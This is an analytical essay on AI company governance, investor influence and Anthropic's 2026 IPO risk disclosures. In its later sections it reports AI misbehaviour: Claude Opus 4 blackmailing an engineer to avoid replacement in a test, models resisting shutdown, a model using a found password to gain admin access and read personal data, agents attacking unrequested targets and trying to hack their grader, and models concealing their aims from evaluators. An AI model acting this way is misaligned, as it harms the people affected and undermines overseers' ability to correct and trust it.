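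Sincerity is the easiest of the three questions to settle, at least in principle, because it can be tested by comparing what executives say in private with what they say in public. Internal messages that planned the warnings as publicity would be strong evidence of insincerity. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives instead soften their language for the press. He had worked at Anthropic for less than two months and at OpenAI before that, so he had heard some of the executives' private conversations but not all. Emails and meeting notes from many years would be stronger evidence, provided the recipients weren't possible donors.

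### What investors make of the end of the world

Two days after Coxon resigned, Axios published *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), a report on how people in finance had reacted. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse, and added that the question didn't come up much in meetings.

Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, went further, arguing that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, and optional spending becomes compulsory. He also thought the attention was welcome. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," he said, referring to the tour on which a company presents itself to investors before listing.

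Others were less sure. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the talk would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an operational failure like the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

Peck spoke to a handful of people, most of whom analyse companies or manage other people's money. Their answers can't show how common each view is, but at least one prominent analyst among them sees the advertising effect that the critics describe.

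An investor can believe an AI company's warning of catastrophe and still want the company's shares. In a hypothetical example, a share will be worth $300 if AI becomes enormously powerful and people keep control of it, $50 if AI turns out to be ordinary, and nothing after a catastrophe. An alarming announcement persuades investors that powerful AI is more likely and harder to control than they had thought.

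| | Before the warning | After the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI becomes enormously powerful | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 10% | 20% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 2% | 6% |
| Average value of the share | $94 | $107 |

The share is worth 14% more even though the chance of catastrophe has tripled. Selling the share wouldn't protect the investor from a catastrophe, and money would be useless in one. This may be why Sarma and his colleagues don't discuss the subject, since they could think the danger is real and still see no way to address it through a portfolio.

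### The Monday after the call to slow down

Share prices moved on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei asked for a slowdown. The Asian figures come from *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The New York closing prices come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and the morning prices come from Roytburg.

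| Company | Change in share price | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank | down 10% | Asian trading |
| SK Hynix | down more than 6% | Asian trading |
| AMD | down 4% | New York close |
| Nvidia | down 3.3% | New York close |
| Amazon | down about 1.6% | New York morning |
| Meta | up about 1.4% | New York morning |
| Microsoft | up 1.6% | New York morning |
| Alphabet | up almost 2% | New York morning |

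Chipmakers lose orders if AI companies stop expanding, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, could also lose. But Luria told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they had, so a slowdown might even improve their cash flow. The technology analyst Dan Ives suggested a different reason for some of the gains, which was that Meta and others could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

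The call to slow down did not lift AI shares in general, if that was its aim. Investors seem to have reacted differently to Coxon's warning a few days earlier, perhaps because a pause in construction would affect next year's profits, whereas extinction would affect everyone. Critics who say that frightening people helps sell AI should therefore distinguish claims that AI is dangerous from proposals to build less of it.

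Even this reading is uncertain, because other events that day could also have pushed technology shares down. Oil passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Microsoft and Alphabet shares had also been slightly lower before the New York market opened, so the same news accompanied both falls and rises within hours.

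### Why a higher price proves little

Anthropic had no public share price that Monday, but its valuation rose by at least a third between May and November. It issued the loudest warnings in its history during that period, so a critic might conclude that the warnings helped raise the valuation.

As with the Pentagon dispute, revenue growth could explain most or all of the rise. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion by September, 38% more than in May.

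A more basic difficulty is that progress in AI can cause both the warning and the higher price. When a company trains a much stronger model, its safety researchers have more reason to worry, and the company also has a better product to sell. Warnings and prices would then rise together even if no investor read the warnings. Dotan and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in the spring set off a rush to buy cyber-defence tools. Anthropic had described the model as both dangerous and very good, so it is unclear from the rush which of these customers were responding to.

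Researchers could learn more by studying many warnings that came as a surprise and did not accompany a new model, and comparing the movement of AI companies' share prices with that of similar shares over the same few hours. They would need to treat calls for a slowdown separately. A cleaner test would be an experiment in which investors judged the same company with or without a warning from its founder, much as angel investors judged the recorded question sessions in Kanze's study. If the warning alone raised their offers, fear would be helping to raise money, whether or not the founder believed the warning.

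### Did investors choose the worriers?

Founders may talk about catastrophe because people who already worry about it tend to start AI companies, rather than because investors taught them to. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* notes that effective altruists, longtermists and members of the related "rationalist" movement are common both among people building AI and among those warning about it. These groups were discussing superintelligence when most investors thought it was science fiction.

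Investors could then end up backing worried founders without meaning to. Suppose that 20 of 100 would-be founders believe superhuman AI is possible soon, and that 12 of those 20 fear it, compared with only four of the other 80. If an investor backs only the believers because they have the biggest ambitions, 60% of the founders in the portfolio will be worried, compared with 16% of the whole group.

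Some early funders did want founders who worried about catastrophe. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who backed Anthropic's first round, were safety donors, and Musk came to OpenAI partly because of his own fears. Their choices are good evidence that donors and sympathetic investors select for worried founders, but poor evidence about ordinary venture firms. Founders can also raise plenty of money without predicting disaster, as LeCun's company did.

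Changes in leaders' language over time could help to separate selection from learning. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025. The leaders expressed more faith in technology after the launch of ChatGPT, when investors were putting in large sums, which one would not expect if they had learned that fear sells best. But they often mentioned risks only to introduce proposals for more technology, which would suit a sales pitch. Fourteen texts are too few to decide the matter, and they predate the warnings of 2026.

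A better test would compare what funded founders and founders rejected by the same investors had written before their first pitch. If the funded founders were already more worried than rejected founders with equally ambitious plans, investors were probably choosing them for that worry. If the two groups started out equally worried and only the funded founders later became more alarmed, selection couldn't explain the change. Researchers would then have to find out whether those founders had learned what investors like to hear or had seen what their models could do.

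## Who can overrule whom at an AI company

Investors' views about danger affect a company's safety decisions only if investors can influence those decisions. People who blame investors for the race to build powerful AI assume they can, while Conjecture's leaders think investors make little difference. Investors' influence depends partly on the company's charter, which sets out who can dismiss whom, and partly on who could hurt the company by leaving.

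### Votes, seats and vetoes

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. In a typical startup, the founders fill some board seats and the venture investors fill others. Investors also negotiate vetoes over a few major steps, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that rank ahead of theirs. These vetoes protect the investors' money and don't normally cover a decision to release or delay a product.

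Some companies issue several classes of shares, so an owner's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company. Suppose founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, and their shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The founders have 100 votes and the other owners have 90, so the founders can outvote everyone else if they vote together. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

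Anthropic had seven board seats before its IPO. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who filled them. Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The other four seats belonged to a trust with no financial stake in the company. Razavi could have argued for a faster launch, but she would have needed other directors to agree.

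### Power without votes

When a company has only six months of money left, an investor with no votes can demand a new chief executive or an earlier launch in exchange for funding, because the board's only alternative may be to close the company. Investors have much less of this power if other investors are eager to replace them or the company has savings.

Suppliers of computing have a similar hold over a company that can't train or run its models without them. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its S-1. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in IOUs instead of rent for chips. The IOUs carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the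 contract calls a "Breach Period".

A revenue target gives Anthropic more reason to avoid any delay that would make it miss the target, though it doesn't require the company to skip a safety test. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies, so outsiders can't work out how long it could delay and still meet them.

Employees have power too, because a frontier AI company depends on researchers who could find another job within days. Many hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, so they have reason to oppose anything that would lower the share price. But some might leave over safety, as Jacob Coxon did.

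### Weiss's case against outside guardians

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their decisions from financial pressure by giving formal power to people with no stake in the profits. The legal scholar Gad Weiss calls these people "Alignment Stewards". In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), he argues that governments should be sceptical of such arrangements and encourage them only if they improve companies' decisions and don't drive away the money and talent that responsible companies need. He thinks the best-known versions struggle to meet either condition.

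Weiss first considers a case in which the guardians want only what is best for society and can outvote everyone else on the board. They want to hold back a risky model, but the company's main funder threatens to leave if they do. If the company then failed, a less careful rival might take its place. Guardians who care about the public could reasonably release the model to prevent that, so their good intentions don't protect them from the threat.

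A company may neglect a danger because its managers want profit or because nobody recognised the danger. Removing a director's financial stake helps only with the first problem. It may make the second worse, since outside directors usually know less about the technology than the founders do and have to rely on what managers tell them.

Weiss also notes that a profit cap, which limits how much investors can earn on their shares, won't restrain an investor whose main aim is something else. A cloud company, for example, may want early access to new technology or a large customer for its data centres, and it can earn money through its contracts with the AI company however low the cap is.

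A cap on returns can also discourage investors from paying for safety. For example, an investor might hold a stake worth $100 million today, with returns capped at that amount. A long programme of safety work would give the stake an even chance of being worth $300 million or $60 million. Without the cap, the programme would be attractive because it would raise the stake's average value to $180 million. With the cap, the investor would receive either $100 million or $60 million, an average of $80 million, and should oppose the programme.

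Weiss also doubts that a company's legal form matters much. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, partly so that its directors can put safety ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. But directors of ordinary companies can usually do the same if they can plausibly argue that safety will benefit shareholders in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess them, and venture investors seldom sue because suing would damage their reputations.

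Unusual structures can also put off investors and staff, who are used to standard terms and large potential rewards. If only careful companies adopt these structures, careless ones may find it easier to raise money.

### How strong is the argument?

If a funder walks away and the company fails, the funder's shares become worthless, and a funder that is also a cloud provider loses a customer. Guardians who know this can sometimes refuse the funder's demands. Weiss's argument applies best to a company that is short of money and has one main backer, and less well to Anthropic in late 2026, which had $131 billion in hand before its IPO and several rival suppliers.

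Guardians don't need to be the best engineers either, because they can hire experts. They may be better placed than a founder to ask whether the company is rationalizing a decision to launch. To do that, they need access to staff and test results, which a board seat helps them get.

A modest argument for profit caps is that they can reduce what investors gain from speed. In the earlier example of the $5 million bet on speed, a faster launch was worth $3 million to the investor. If a cap had cut the possible payout from $150 million to $50 million, it would have been worth only $1 million. The investor would still have preferred the faster launch, but would have had less reason to oppose a board that chose caution.

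Since Weiss developed his argument, a court has found one situation in which the legal form does matter. When an ordinary Delaware corporation is up for sale, its directors may have to get the best price for shareholders. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that this duty doesn't apply to directors of a public benefit corporation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). Anthropic's directors could therefore turn down a rich buyer they considered reckless, but they wouldn't have to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

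The cost of unusual structures is hard to measure. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its shares. Five months later the company completed the largest IPO on record, so any discount was clearly bearable. But Anthropic had revenue that few companies could match, and investors might be less willing to back a two-year-old startup with the same charter. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't refute Weiss's claim that the costs are too high for most AI startups.

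### OpenAI removes its chief executive

OpenAI gave its nonprofit's board about as much formal power as a company can. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit kept full control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft later committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

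On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No investor could overrule the decision. But over the weekend investors pressed for his return, and by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman.

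By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Weiss's argument predicts this outcome. The directors had the votes to dismiss him, but if they had kept him out, they would soon have been running a company with almost no staff.

We can learn less about venture capitalists from this episode than it first seems, because the staff's threat to leave mattered most. The threat was credible because Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them all. Staff had a financial motive, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Many also liked Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. We can't tell from the letter how much each reason counted.

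The board's dispute with Altman wasn't clearly about safety either. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The crisis therefore shows how hard it can be for a board to remove a popular chief executive, but staff might not have threatened to resign if the board had only delayed a model by three months.

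### What OpenAI's investors got in 2025

Investors got more of what they wanted two years later. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to restructure. Critics feared that the nonprofit would lose control and that the profit caps would be removed. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise a public letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. The signatories included three Nobel laureates.

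In OpenAI's next funding round, SoftBank didn't need a board seat to press the company to restructure. It had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, after reaching agreements with both attorneys general. The restructuring removed the caps and gave investors ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation. But the nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. State officials, whom Weiss's startup investors don't normally have to face, thus preserved much of the nonprofit's formal control.

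The agreement may not be permanent. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

### Anthropic's trust, as designed in 2023

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that directors would answer to somebody other than investors. It explained in 2023 that, as a public benefit corporation, it allowed its directors to consider the public but didn't make them accountable to it, because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. The Trust had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave it a special class of stock that let it elect a growing number of directors, including a majority within four years, and gave investors one seat of their own.

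Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events rather than run the company. For example, they would make sure that its leaders checked new models for catastrophic risks instead of always trying to be first to market.

Anthropic also called the Trust an experiment and allowed a supermajority of stockholders (well above half) to change its powers without the trustees' consent. The share required would rise over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. Critics thought the provision might defeat the Trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

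According to Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust had gained its board majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But another director appointed by the Trust resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, with Dario Amodei entitled to break most ties. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

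### The founders' share

Anthropic's IPO changed who could overrule whom. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its shareholders to give Amodei and his six co-founders collective voting control. The S-1 then described five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
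| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

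The founders' class is a single share, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. It lets the founders fill the board seats that the Trust doesn't control, so investors no longer have a seat of their own. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders could sell or donate nearly all their shares and still control the vote.

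The public in effect decides a vote when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share. Lichtenberg explains that the share's votes then follow those of the Class A shareholders, so if Class A holders split 70 to 30, the founders' share does too. Anthropic warns buyers that their votes will otherwise rarely change a result.

The founders can't use their 50.1% to choose the Trust's directors, but Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that they can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. On that reading, insiders hold the power to overrule. In accounts from 2023, that power belonged to a supermajority of stockholders, and Fortune still described it as the investors' power in June 2026. According to Rijo, employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who left for a rival in protest could no longer vote.

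Suppose the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model and the founders didn't. With a full board, the directors could order the delay and replace Amodei if he refused. The founders' best response would be to win over the employees, whose support would then decide the outcome, much as it did informally at OpenAI in 2023. The employees might side with the Trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, but those who own shares would also have money at stake.

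The Trust's own priorities are uncertain too. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was among those who had left. The trustees serving with Shah were a former Federal Reserve chairman, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

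The Trust also does not approve most releases. According to the S-1, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether risk assessments are adequate. Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

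Outside shareholders could in theory go to court to make the trustees follow the trust agreement. Sharma found that they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case. At the IPO price, that much stock would be worth very roughly $100 billion.

The founders' control will end if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The Trust will still elect the majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

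### How investors could still matter

At a company like this, investors can't approve or block a safety decision by voting. Their norms could still affect the decision through the terms of the next financing, their earlier choice of which founders to fund, or habits the founders picked up while raising money.

If financing influences a company's decisions, it should show in their timing. A company that shortens its tests just before a funding round closes or a revenue target falls due, and takes longer when it has plenty of cash, is probably letting financing affect its judgment. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Even if Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments fell due evenly over ten years, three months would cost it about $20 billion. The delay might also lose it customers, but Anthropic could pay the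 $20 billion from savings, so the need for another funding round would be a poor explanation if it rushed out a model in early 2027.

The effects of investors' choice of founders can last much longer. Spark and others backed Anthropic's founders when the company was worth a few billion dollars, and the same seven people now control the vote at a company worth $1.5 trillion. If the Trust's directors chose a new chief executive, who then began to delay models that the founders would have released under the same financial conditions, that would show that the choice of founders had mattered. If nothing changed, competition or the company's bills would be more likely to explain when it releases models.

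Habits are the hardest to detect, because a founder who has learned to value speed may sincerely think it is good for the world. Researchers would learn most from decisions with no money at stake, such as whether to publish a worrying test result about a model the company has already decided not to sell. A founder who still plays down the result may be treating regulators like investors. Fear of new laws could produce the same behaviour, so researchers would need to compare founders who had spent years pitching to investors with laboratory heads who never had to.

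## What AI companies tell investors about danger

A founder who has learned to reassure investors might describe a danger mildly to them and starkly to everyone else. Outsiders had an unusual chance to check this in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic published a long list of warnings for prospective shareholders while its chief executive was publishing essays for the public about many of the same dangers.

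### Why risk factors are so long

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main things that could harm an investor's stake in the "risk factors" section of its S-1 filing. If the S-1 contains an important falsehood, or leaves out something investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses without having to show that it meant to mislead them.

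Lawyers therefore have good reason to include almost every danger. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its IPO. If the price later fell by $20 because of a danger the company had known about and left out, buyers could claim up to $19.6 billion. Even if the chance of that were one in 10,000, leaving the danger out would cost Anthropic about $2 million on average, while adding a sentence about it costs almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to hundreds of other unlikely dangers.

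A warning in an S-1 is therefore weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Lawyers would give the same advice to leaders who worry a great deal about AI and to leaders who think the worry is absurd, and both would probably follow it.

*The State of AI*, a news site, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that Anthropic used to risk little by talking about existential danger, because such talk helped its brand, but that a statement in a prospectus carries legal liability. That liability, however, falls mostly on companies that omit or understate a danger, and a shareholder can hardly sue a company for warning of a catastrophe that never came.

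Liability does make statements about the past more informative. A company can mislead investors by writing that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook partly because it had described misuse of its users' data as a mere possibility after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. Cases like this probably explain why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

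Risk factors as a group are also informative. The accounting researcher John Campbell and his colleagues found in 2014 that American companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced.

### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Meta went public in 2012, and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines few people think could end humanity, used 50,400 words. Finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

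In September, a columnist in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. The warning in the company's SEC filing began with "Concerns have been raised". According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic said that people inside the company, as well as outside researchers, regulators and others, feared that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

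That sentence doesn't show whether Anthropic shares the concerns. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety leaders, had been much plainer in September. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Anthropic also warned investors that it could lose insight into its own models. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes passages warning that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Models have also become better at concealing their aims, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This admission is important because a reassuring test result means less if the model can hide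 what the test is looking for.

Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It disclosed uncapped indemnities (promises to cover others' losses without limit) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance had not fully covered, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If a disaster did more damage than Anthropic and its insurers could pay for, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

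Some of the entries describe things that had already happened:

- In one of the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.
- AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
- Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that could give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons.

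Anthropic had already made most of this public, so an investor who followed the company closely would have learned little.

The S-1 describes all these dangers as threats to the company. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could hurt Anthropic's business. A serious accident with another company's AI could also hurt Anthropic by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Risk factors exist to protect investors, so Anthropic had to describe safety risks as investment risks, which leaves out some of the harm.

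### The founders' letter and the roadshow

Under US rules, a company's recorded roadshow for investors can't contradict the prospectus, but the company decides what to emphasise.

The roadshow video on Anthropic's IPO website has 11 chapters. One is called "Frontier and safety research". Three are about customers: the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. The rest cover subjects such as products, computing and the financial model. Going by the titles, safety gets about as much room as each of these customers, though the speakers may discuss safety in other chapters too.

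Anthropic's founders also acknowledged in a letter to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This describes people misusing AI, which is less unsettling than AI that nobody can control. They wrote that they had founded the company largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On the website, the letter appears beside a passage about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, all of which depend on the world managing AI well.

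Anthropic did acknowledge to investors that it might look financially irresponsible, saying that some of its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

The warnings evidently didn't deter many buyers. Anthropic began the roadshow on November 10 by offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). It eventually sold more than 825 million, at $83 each.

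### One danger in four kinds of document

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. Anthropic has discussed this danger in the S-1, in chief executive Dario Amodei's essays, on the roadshow and in system cards, the safety reports it issues with its models. The table uses the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, which is older than the other documents but reports a blackmail test that helps explain a warning in the S-1.

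| Document | Who acts | Stated likelihood | Stated consequence | Promised response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, in a test | Blackmail in 84% of runs of one version | A threat to an engineer at an invented company | Release, since Anthropic saw no major new risk |
| First essay, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents; "we", who must slow down | No percentage, but possible in 6 to 12 months | A takeover of the internet, then worse | Outside evaluators now, a slower pace with other companies |
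| S-1, October 2026 | AI systems that "could" act alone | None | Existential risk to humanity, harm to the business | Safeguards that Anthropic calls incomplete |
| Roadshow website, November 2026 | Anthropic, "mitigating" risks | None | Unnamed "risks" in the opening text | The company's mission |
| Second essay, November 2026 | Developers and governments | "Very small" if they choose well | People lose control of a model | New laws, with some voluntary steps first |

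The essays are the most urgent of these. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

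He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on other people.

In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger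 model could help build the next one.

The system card is the most exact, reporting both what the model did and how often. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it. Other emails revealed that the engineer was having an affair. Even in a version where the replacement shared Claude's values, Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other options, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Mills's account of the S-1 describes the same kind of behaviour as something AI models in general have exhibited, and gives no rate.

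These differences don't prove that Anthropic softens bad news for investors. Engineers report rates because they run tests, lawyers avoid predictions that a court could later examine, and essayists want to persuade. The documents were also written at different times. In January, before the summer's incidents, Amodei (2026) warned the public against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and expressed deep faith in humanity's ability to prevail. Over the next eight months he became more alarmed, though he was still writing for the public.

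The four break-ins allow a fairer comparison, because Anthropic described them to different readers at about the same time. In a technical assessment in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors a month later that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Both statements can be true, since a model can do its assigned task recklessly, but the statement to investors emphasises the problems Anthropic didn't find rather than the recklessness it described in September.

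The lack of any stated likelihood is harder to explain as a matter of style. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. At Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, even a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $150 billion, more than the company had raised before the IPO. US rules don't require companies to give odds for their risk factors, and Amodei's figure is a personal guess. Still, few chief executives have publicly estimated such a high chance of an event that would wipe out their shareholders, and a buyer who read only the risk factors would not have learned of his estimate.

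### Self-improving AI as danger and as plan

Public and investor messages differ most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September Amodei told the public that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

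Anthropic told investors about the danger, warning in its risk factors that such progress could outrun its safeguards. The two messages are also compatible. Amodei's November proposal would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, so a company could support it and still automate much of its research. But if the two aims conflicted, someone who bought shares because of the business plan would expect different decisions from Anthropic than someone reassured by the essay. Conjecture's investors and donors were in a similar position.

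Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in the evaluators. But twelve days after the IPO was priced, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model while asking for mandatory checks on the industry.

### Too alarming, too mild, or about the wrong people

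Readers of the S-1 disagreed about whether Anthropic had said too much or too little. Mills called its warnings the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as "unusually exhaustive". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

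Mills and Mowshowitz could both be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its own staff say they believe. No other company had warned its shareholders about extinction so openly, but Anthropic still described the danger more mildly than Hubinger did.

Mowshowitz's point about grammar deserves some caution, because lawyers write most risk factors in this impersonal way. His stronger point is that Anthropic also played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Shareholders would want to know about those costs, so the usual legal incentive to disclose should have pushed the company to be more open about them.

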